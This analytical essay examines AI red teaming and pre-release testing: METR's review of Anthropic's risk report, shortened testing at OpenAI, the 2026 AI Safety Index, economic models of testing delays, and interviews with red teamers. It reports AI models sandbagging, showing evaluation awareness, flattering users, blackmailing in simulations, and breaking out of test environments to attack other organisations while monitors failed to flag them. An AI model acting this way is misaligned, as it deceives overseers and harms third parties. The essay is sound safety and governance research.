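In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It considers it unlikely that its models are hiding strong abilities, and expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the remaining possible harm. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests partly on the company's tests, so it is weaker if those tests are bad at finding what they look for. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

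Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

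The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. The review shows that outside experts with confidential information didn't consider the company's clean results sufficient, though it doesn't show that the models are dangerously misaligned. The experts' main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable.

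### Visible faults and situations nobody tried

Red teaming works best on faults that appear in ordinary conversation and a reader can recognise. In the AuditBench experiment, the agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form emotional bonds just by chatting. A human auditor could also recognise open sabotage once an agent had produced examples of it. The false claims of approval that the kitchenware shop found are also faults of this kind.

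Different methods find different faults, even among fairly visible ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations produced by Petri, its overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its successes on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A developer that chose a method by its average score would miss some faults that the other method could find.

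Red teaming is much less dependable when a model behaves badly only under a particular condition or deliberately underperforms. Tests are also likely to miss failures that appear only with many agents or after many hours. Anthropic's seven problem runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, far longer than a typical conversation with a human tester.

But Mythos 5's behaviour was common in the right situation. A failure that occurs in 80% of runs will almost certainly appear within three tries, so rarity doesn't explain why Anthropic missed it. The company hadn't built that situation before. This supports the people who value red teaming for its imagination, and it is also the best argument against treating a completed exercise as reassurance. Testing new situations still uncovers failures. Anthropic had made substantial progress on its old tests of blackmail by AI agents, but it found more harmful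 behaviour when researchers used Petri to simulate other workplaces.

A better study would give several independent teams the same large set of models, some with planted flaws and some without. The flaws should vary in how often they appear and how the researchers planted them. The teams should have different amounts of access and time, and they should not know how many models are flawed. The set should be large because chance has more effect on the results of small experiments. If a team found 14 of 20 flaws, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If it found 70 of 100, the range would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

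The searchers in the final sandbagging game spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At that pace, 100 flawed models and 50 harmless ones would take each team 7,200 person-hours, or nearly four years of one person's work. Automated agents could do part of the searching, but the study would also have to measure what they miss.

Planted flaws alone can't show whether red teaming finds the failures that matter, because nobody can be sure that they resemble natural ones. Before each release, developers would also need to record what their testers expected, then compare it with what happened over the following year. When a serious failure occurred, outside investigators would have to find its cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR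 acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

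## How much testing is done before release

The claim that AI companies often skip red teaming can mean several things. A company might do no adversarial testing, or it might test for only a few days. It might test an earlier version than the one it releases, keep the results to itself, or start testing only after its own staff are using the model. The leading American developers do test, but there is evidence of each of the other shortcuts among them. For many smaller companies, outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested the product.

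Few people who work on AI safety defend skipping red teaming. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. They define this as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. About half of the 51 who replied worked at such companies, and 98% of respondents agreed that the companies should commission external red teams.

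Respondents could agree without committing to much, because the survey's 50 statements didn't specify how to carry out each practice. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this raised the scores. Support was also weaker for less obvious cases. On a scale from −2 to 2, red teaming averaged 1.8, while treating an updated model like a new one averaged 1.1 and treating internal use like public release averaged 1.0. OpenAI faced one of these less obvious cases with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it released without formal red teaming because the change seemed minor.

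### From six months to a few days

Almost all the public figures on testing time concern OpenAI, and no two of them measure the same thing.

| Model | Reported time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | The whole period of testing before release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint before release |
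| o3, April 2025 | Days | The time some staff and other testers had |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Two to three weeks | The longest continuous access of any outside tester |

The contrast between GPT-4 and o3 comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who described shorter and less thorough tests. The word "reckless" in City AM's headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, comes from a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious. According to Windows Central, GPT-4's testers did not find dangerous capabilities until two months into their work, so a test lasting a few days might well have missed them.

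The length of a testing period doesn't show how much work was done. OpenAI had 41 outside experts on GPT-4 during its six months of testing, and Ofcom reported that they spent 10 to 40 hours each. That is 410 to 1,640 hours in total, not counting OpenAI's own staff. If the experts spread their work evenly, they did at most about 550 hours in the first two months, which 14 people working full time could do in a week. So a short test can involve as much work as a long one, but it can't easily give testers time to come back with better ideas, or give the company time to retrain the model and have the same people attack it again.

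In its defence, OpenAI said it had become more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly through automation.

The figure for GPT-4o is better supported than the one for o3 because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed it. The Washington Post revealed the schedule in 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people said that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

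The team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result could then change what customers got without delaying the launch. The plan was weaker on analysis, since the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

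OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. The single week also excludes much other testing. Outside red teamers tested GPT-4o from March to June. Some of their work came after the May launch, but OpenAI held back some of the multimedia features in the meantime.

Nine months after that launch, METR got access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that it "conducted extensive safety evaluations prior to deployment". That can be true, since METR was only one of the testers, but someone who read only the card would not guess that a well-known outside evaluator had so little time.

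METR was more openly dissatisfied with its testing of o3. It said it had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected the model to perform better with more testing effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The main danger of a short capability test is that it tends to make a model look less capable than it is, because when the model fails a task, the tester may not have time to find out whether the task was too hard or the scaffold was broken.

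METR's complaint doesn't show that testing time was shrinking. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, All Global News' repost of the TechCrunch article, includes a later clarification that METR did not mean it had less time with o3 than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. The GPT-5.5 figure doesn't show that testing time has grown since then, because it is for the tester who had the most time, and the others may have had only a few days.

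### Earlier versions and older results

A developer that wants months of testing has to begin before the model is finished. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints and then developed them further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models (both views are in The Decoder's account). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's claim unless someone also tests the finished model.

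By 2026 some companies were disclosing whether the model they released was the same version they had tested. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on their safety practices and includes a survey that five of them completed. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. Google said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and acknowledged that it hadn't mentioned them in the model card. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.5 both early checkpoints and the final candidates for release.

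The Financial Times also criticized OpenAI over fine-tuning tests, in which a developer gives a model extra training in a dangerous subject to find out how much it could help a determined misuser. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the newspaper, had run them only on older and weaker models. A year later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had run none on GPT-5.5 and had instead tested a version without trained refusals, which it considers appropriate for a model whose weights it doesn't publish. It did run fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss, whose weights it does publish. The distinction is reasonable, because people need a model's weights to retrain it however they like.

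Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, are a clearer case of a test that companies leave out. The index found no mention of a new uplift trial for any of the nine companies' current models. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI hadn't mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was included in a trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, but the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions no trial. Relying on an old trial makes sense if the new model is only slightly more capable, but after several small improvements, the tested model may be considerably weaker than the one on sale.

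### Missing and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Anyone could use it for free, but Google had published nothing about safety testing, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. At a summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. Fortune (2025) wrote that critics thought Google had also broken commitments to the US government.

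By way of explanation, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the model was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. About three weeks after the release, the company published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager". Google told Fortune that a fuller report would come "once per model family", and a longer one appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI.

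Labeling a public model "experimental" may warn users to expect mistakes, but it doesn't make the model harder to misuse. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the March release, so any findings from the institute could have improved later versions but couldn't have affected the decision to release the first one.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said the model didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model" (AllSides (2025) reprints part of TechCrunch's report). Nolan explains that GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, since o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. A less capable model is less likely to have dangerous abilities, but it can still be easier to jailbreak or treat a distressed user worse, because those depend on how OpenAI trained it.

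Other companies published reports that were late or lacked detail. The GPT-4o system card is dated 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, published in November 2025, included test scores for biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, but no risk level for the model and no information on whether anyone outside the company had tested it.

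Whether a company publishes its test results is a poor guide to how long it tested. OpenAI published a system card for o3, the model at the centre of the complaints about rushed testing. The card reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and placed o3 below the company's High threshold in all three areas of risk it tracks. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, yet may have tested it for longer. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model.

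The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its index relies mainly on what companies disclose, that it can't verify their claims, and that it finds it hard to tell poor testing from poor disclosure. There is also more evidence about some companies than others. OpenAI looks worst on testing time largely because its staff and partners have talked to reporters and because it answered the institute's question about how long outside testers had. Anthropic left that question blank, so the index doesn't show how long its outside testers had.

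### Nine developers in 2026

The institute collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the release of models such as GPT-6 Astra. Its findings on outside testing before release were:

| Developer and model | Outside safety testers before release | Longest access | Finished before wide internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | At least five organisations, including AISI | Two to three weeks | No |
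| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research | Not stated | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | – | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – | – |

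Four of the nine companies definitely had outsiders test their models before release, and only Z.ai said that it had commissioned no such tests. Whether the other four did is unknown, so between one and five of the nine skipped outside testing. It would be fair to say that companies "often" skip it if the number is five, but not if it is one.

The table counts organisations, not how much work each one did. Some of Meta's eight helped to design tests for biological risks and interpret the results, and one organisation with good access might find more than several with little. Still, the leading companies are doing better than the complaints of 2025 might suggest, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that September.

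### Open weights and borrowed models

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have all published model weights, but they have published the least evidence of testing before release. According to the index, the documents for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 include no tests for dangerous abilities. In its technical report, Z.ai says that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding security holes in real software. Z.ai presents this only as an ability, though a safety team might treat it as a warning.

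Three of these four developers are Chinese, and the institute warns its graders against judging them by the habits of American companies, which tend to publish more of their policies. Chinese law regulates AI services directly, so some checks may take place without a public report. Of the four, only Z.ai answered the survey. A developer can publish a model's weights without testing it less, as OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss show.

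The evidence is thinner still for the far larger number of firms, such as the kitchenware shop, that build products on someone else's model. The shop's supplier may have tested the underlying model for months and published a long system card, but neither would show whether the refund agent accepts a customer's claim that staff approved a refund. If the shop had skipped its own exercise, there would be no public record of that.

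*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) comes closer to such firms than most research does. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, including staff at technology companies and independent testing firms. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews suggest that some harms to vulnerable users stay invisible until a product is in use, a sign that testing is too narrow. But the researchers recruited only people involved in the work, so the study can't show how many companies have nobody doing it.

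Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but more slowly than they are putting AI to use. A firm can also adopt such a policy without ever red-teaming its own chatbot. For the companies whose AI products most people encounter at work or in shops, there is no reliable figure for how many red-team before launch.

### Testing before internal use

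Even thorough testing before release can come late if the company's own staff have already been using the model for weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal deployment, which the institute's survey defines as many teams having access for normal use. Meta said its tests finished before that point, so finishing earlier is possible, at least for a company in Meta's position.

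Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought that too little red teaming was "potentially a factor" in some of the summer's incidents, but didn't name one.

OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they attacked three companies. Testers have to turn some safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so these admissions are better evidence of a gap in protection than of skipped testing. The models were least restrained at a stage when the companies still knew relatively little about how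 they would behave.

OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.5 is the stronger evidence, because it concerns everyday work. Tests that finish after staff have started using a model come too late to prevent harm from that early use. OpenAI accepts that internal use is itself a risk once a model is good enough at hacking. It told the institute that it was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards for internal use, and that another model already reviewed its internal coding agents' full conversations for signs of misbehaviour. But the company's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing during the Hugging Face break-in.

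## Why organisations cut testing short

People who complained about rushed testing at OpenAI blamed launch dates, while the company said automation had made testing more efficient, and both could be right. A company might cut testing because a rival is about to release something similar, or because the people who want more testing have little say over the launch. Its managers might also have weighed a delay carefully and decided that another two weeks of testing would find too little to justify the wait. These explanations overlap, since a manager who considers a delay will also consider the customers who might leave.

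### The price of two weeks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is ready to launch a model and its red team asks for 14 more days. Each day of delay costs the company $2 million in profit, or $28 million in total. There is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would do $1 billion of harm, and the extra testing would catch 80% of such flaws. The harm that testing can be expected to prevent is:

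0.05 × 0.80 × $1 billion = $40 million

The company would bear only 20% of the harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, so testing is worth $8 million to the company and $40 million to society. A company that considers only its own finances will launch now, because waiting costs it $20 million more than it gains, even though waiting would be better for society.

The managers can refuse to wait without being careless, even if they believe every figure the red team gives them. They would agree to wait if the company bore at least 70% of the harm, or if the chance of such a flaw were at least 17.5%. A delay would be worthwhile for society if that chance were at least 3.5%.

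Competition increases the company's loss from a delay. Suppose that $22 million of the $28 million is business the company would lose to rivals, and the other $6 million is what it would lose from starting sales later even without them.

| What rivals do | Cost of waiting | Value of testing to the company | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay their own launches by 14 days too | $6 million | $8 million | Gain of $2 million |
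| Carry on as usual | $28 million | $8 million | Loss of $20 million |
| Release a better model during the delay | $60 million | $8 million | Loss of $52 million |

The model and its possible flaw are the same in all three rows. The balance of benefits and harms changes much less for society than for the company, because customers who go to a rival still get a product. The main exception is misuse, since holding the model back prevents less harm if a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's model. This doesn't apply to a flaw that hurts the company's own users, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice.

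Flaws cost more to fix when testing happens late. Suppose the red team finds a flaw that would do $100 million of harm, of which the company would bear $20 million. Engineers could fix it for $1 million during the design stage. Just before launch, fixing it would take three weeks of redesign and cost $42 million in lost profit. The company would make the early repair but not the late one, although society would benefit from either. Managers who already know they won't fix such a flaw have little reason to pay for the test.

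### Competition between developers

OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements in response to a rival. Goldman and Kahn reported that this drew criticism, but the clause isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever relaxed its requirements.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how such pressure could work among three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three have at stake, but each considers only its own loss, and each has a better chance of winning the market if it arrives first. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with about a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best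 served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's worked example. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research, then sets the strength of competition so that the model produces this result. The model therefore can't show that competition is what drives real companies. It also keeps safety effort fixed, so its results don't directly cover how long companies test.

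The model is more useful for showing why it is hard to name a single cause. Gan removes the two forces, the contest for the market and the harm that falls on others, one at a time. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but averaged over both possible orders, the contest accounts for only 65% of it. Similarly, in the two-week delay example, the company would wait if its rivals waited too, or if it had to bear all the harm itself. Either change is enough, so it makes little sense to blame one force over the other.

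*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment on how people behave in a simple race, with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

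The results did not support the researchers' predictions that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

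If companies behave like this, one company that cuts its testing short could lead another to do the same, even when managers understand the danger. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more cautious players would have been without one. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that releases a flawed model puts other people at risk.

Competition can also favour careful companies if customers want reliable products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and coordination can change the outcome too, so the effect of competition has to be established separately in each setting. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 despite having strong rivals, so competition evidently doesn't settle every decision. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may have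 been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns, which suggests that such delays had been rare.

### Resistance, inertia and minimum compliance

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, including two in pilot interviews, about how organisations treat their red teams. They describe three obstacles. Organisations resist findings that would force them to change a product. Inertia sets in when a team finds little because its surroundings discourage a real search. The third, which they call "mediocracy", is a habit of removing only the worst problems to satisfy a regulator.

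Organisations resist red teaming partly because it starts late. Eleven participants described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described teams that started just before its public release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and may mean missing the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was already hinting that they should "let the blue team win" because it would avoid a lot of trouble later.

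Another tester's team attacked a weather-forecasting system. The testers produced fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be useful for publicity on social media. They also got far enough into the system to pause its weather sensors, which exposed a weakness in the basic design that the defenders couldn't fix. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. A team testing an app for trying on clothes and make-up also faced pressure, because its early results fell short of what Apple required for the App Store. In that case, managers presumably couldn't just tell the testers to lose, because the standard was set outside the company.

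Inertia can affect even a team that management leaves alone. One participant explained that in-house testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults they would expect from that training, and so test where the model is already defended. Another described a manager who told testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The team cannot know whether the fixes worked without retesting those attacks.

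Keyword lists are the clearest example of minimum compliance. At one social media company, four testers divided a list of forbidden words and discussed only the words assigned to them. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. Such a test can't detect harmful advice that contains none of the listed words.

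An engineer at an online retailer explained why the company did only the minimum, aiming to be "the second least" compliant. The engineer said that violations are common in the industry, that regulators are unlikely to single out one company, and that the safest company sacrifices its customers' experience. This reasoning depends on what competitors do and has little to do with how much harm the product might cause.

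Not every organisation behaved this way. Staff at a company building a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress, which they saw as their duty.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such testers have to tell much more experienced colleagues that their design is wrong. The government project probably had no commercial rival to beat, so competition is unlikely to explain the imbalance there.

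Automated tools could have helped these small teams cover more ground, but 11 of the 15 people in the main study didn't rely on them. They had high hopes for such tools but described the existing ones as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many versions. The rest of the team adopted the method, and the red team began to lead exercises that the blue team had previously dominated. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since these interviews, so the same people might be less sceptical now.

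The counts of eleven and four describe what the people in the main study had seen, and can't show how often companies in general test late. Only six of the 15 participants worked inside technology companies. Five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms and two on government projects. Many were new to the work. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and personal referrals, which can bring in people with similar stories. They heard mostly from testers and very little from the managers the testers criticised. Government keyword lists may also be more common in China than elsewhere.

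### Staff who ask for more time

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes similar pressures outside China. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies, checking products for problems such as bias and threats to privacy. Their colleagues were usually friendly and seldom opposed the work in principle, but one participant, called Sam in the paper, said that product teams would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

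Product managers controlled the time and the money, and company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when acting on any major suggestion would cause delay. Participants had better experiences when they could comment on an early design.

Companies' measures of success made the problem worse. Teams had targets for revenue or monthly users, and anyone who wanted to slow a product had to show that doing so would pay. As an intern, a participant called James worked on gathering evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. The evidence had to be convincing, and he never saw any that was strong enough. The imaginary company faces the same difficulty with its two-week delay, because its accountants can estimate the $28 million from last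 month's sales, but the $8 million depends on a flaw that nobody has found.

Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these staff relied on. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Asking for a delay could hurt a career too. Sam said "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do", and another participant left a company partly to avoid becoming the person who had to tell teams to cancel a launch.

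The participants were not red teamers, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working in the industry, supports the same conclusion. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff in several studies had time for only superficial checks, and many met resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time and money for responsible-AI work.

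The figure of 120 refers to studies, not companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, often with the people who wanted more resources, and only nine of the 161 included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues also found that more companies now have formal policies and dedicated staff, and that some involve users in red teaming. Product teams sometimes became more willing to invest in the work once customers asked for it, which is one way competition can lead to more testing.

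A release date can affect how a company tests its models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned senior executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

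This suggests that OpenAI's executives put the deadline ahead of a specific warning from employees. The warning was about security, so it isn't direct evidence that OpenAI tested for too few days. The newspaper's account doesn't make clear whether the executives were worried about a rival, revenue or simply keeping to a plan.

### What the work does to testers

A company can also weaken its testing by treating the testers badly. Most of the organisations Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One participant said testers had to look after their own mental health, and another compared repeatedly labelling harmful material to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. Some felt guilty for adding to their colleagues' distress.

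At one company, managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who found the work upsetting had moved to other tasks or left, and managers thought women were more stable and less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one of only two women in the study, so it can't show how common the practice is.

Like the content moderators who work for social media companies, red teamers review disturbing material, but they also have to invent the attacks that elicit it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that acting as a malicious user causes harms of its own, and that employers should treat testers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. There is still little direct evidence of how serious these harms are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that researchers had studied content moderation extensively but had done little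 empirical work on the psychological effects of red teaming.

Red teaming can also lack prestige among technical researchers. One interviewee with a machine learning background told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that rewriting prompts contributed little to the technology. If ambitious researchers share that opinion, they will prefer to build models, and red teams will have trouble keeping experienced people. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposure to harmful content can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive. Exhausted beginners will probably find less in two weeks of testing than an experienced team would in the same time.

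### When stopping early is sensible

More testing isn't always better. Testers usually find the easiest problems in the first days of an exercise, and each later day tends to add less. Suppose the invented company's red team has about an 11% chance each day of catching the $1 billion flaw, if it exists and is still undiscovered. That gives the team the same 80% chance of catching it within 14 days.

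| Day of testing | Expected harm prevented that day | The company's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.4 million | $1.1 million |
| 9 | $2.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 10 | $1.9 million | $0.4 million |
| 14 | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |

If each day of delay costs society $2 million, testing should stop after nine days, and a company with a 14-day plan is right to cut it to nine. But if most of that money only moves to rivals, the cost to society is about $0.4 million a day, and testing should last about 23 days. The company has no reason to test for even one day, because its own share of the benefit from a day of testing never reaches the $2 million it loses by waiting. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts would therefore cut far more than the five days that might be sensible.

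Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testing with outside experts takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may not be able to do it on a large scale. A shorter exercise can also be part of a better plan, because a company that turns its testers' findings into automated tests may need fewer days of human testing for each release without testing less overall.

Delaying a release can also hurt users. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted one type of prompt injection much better than GPT-5.1 did. If OpenAI had held it back for much longer testing, customers would have kept using a model that was more vulnerable to that attack. The developer has to compare the new model with what people already use rather than with a perfect one.

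The case for stopping early is strongest when the company would bear most of the harm and could undo it. The kitchenware shop loses its own money when its agent wrongly pays a refund. If two more weeks of testing would cost £9,000 and could prevent at most £2,000 in false refunds, the shop can reasonably launch and have its fraud department watch for them. It couldn't justify launching with a flaw that lets strangers interfere with customers' orders on the same grounds, because the harm would fall on customers who had no say in the decision.

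OpenAI has long defended a similar policy, which it calls "iterative deployment", for much larger risks. It releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems appear. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and criticised this approach. He didn't deny that it had worked commercially, and wrote in an essay quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". They disagree about whether a method that suited earlier products is still safe for models that can do much more damage.

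Relying on a company's judgement is a problem because the most important number, the chance of a flaw, is usually a guess. In the two-week example, society should want the full delay if that chance is 5% but not if it is 2%, and no one can reliably measure such a small chance before launch. Managers who want to release the model will find the lower figure easier to believe. Some may not make an estimate. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that small teams couldn't audit every product. The director also denied ever noticing a fairness problem near or after a launch, although academics had publicly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

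### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct evidence points to internal structure as a reason organisations cut testing short. Testers and responsible-AI staff in different countries and types of organisation describe starting late, having little authority and being pressured to keep quiet. Competition very plausibly helps set deadlines, but the evidence that it shortens tests comes largely from theory, a laboratory game and people's impressions. Companies rarely publish their reasons for stopping tests, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a decision was carefully judged or the reasons were an excuse.

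Each explanation makes predictions that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Tests get shorter when a rival's launch is near and longer when rivals fall behind | Organisations without rivals cut testing just as much |
| Internal structure | Companies with the same rivals test for different lengths of time, depending on whether testers can delay a launch | Giving testers that power makes no difference |
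| Reasoned judgement | Risky models get long tests, minor updates get short ones, and managers record their reasons beforehand | Managers shorten tests without estimating what they might miss |

The best evidence on why companies cut testing short would come from unexpected events, because companies can't plan around them. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its competitors had less reason to hurry. If competition determines how long companies test, competitors about to launch a model should have used some of the extra time to test it. Moving a red team from the product department to an independent safety department would give similar evidence about internal structure, provided the company's competitors and products stayed much the same.

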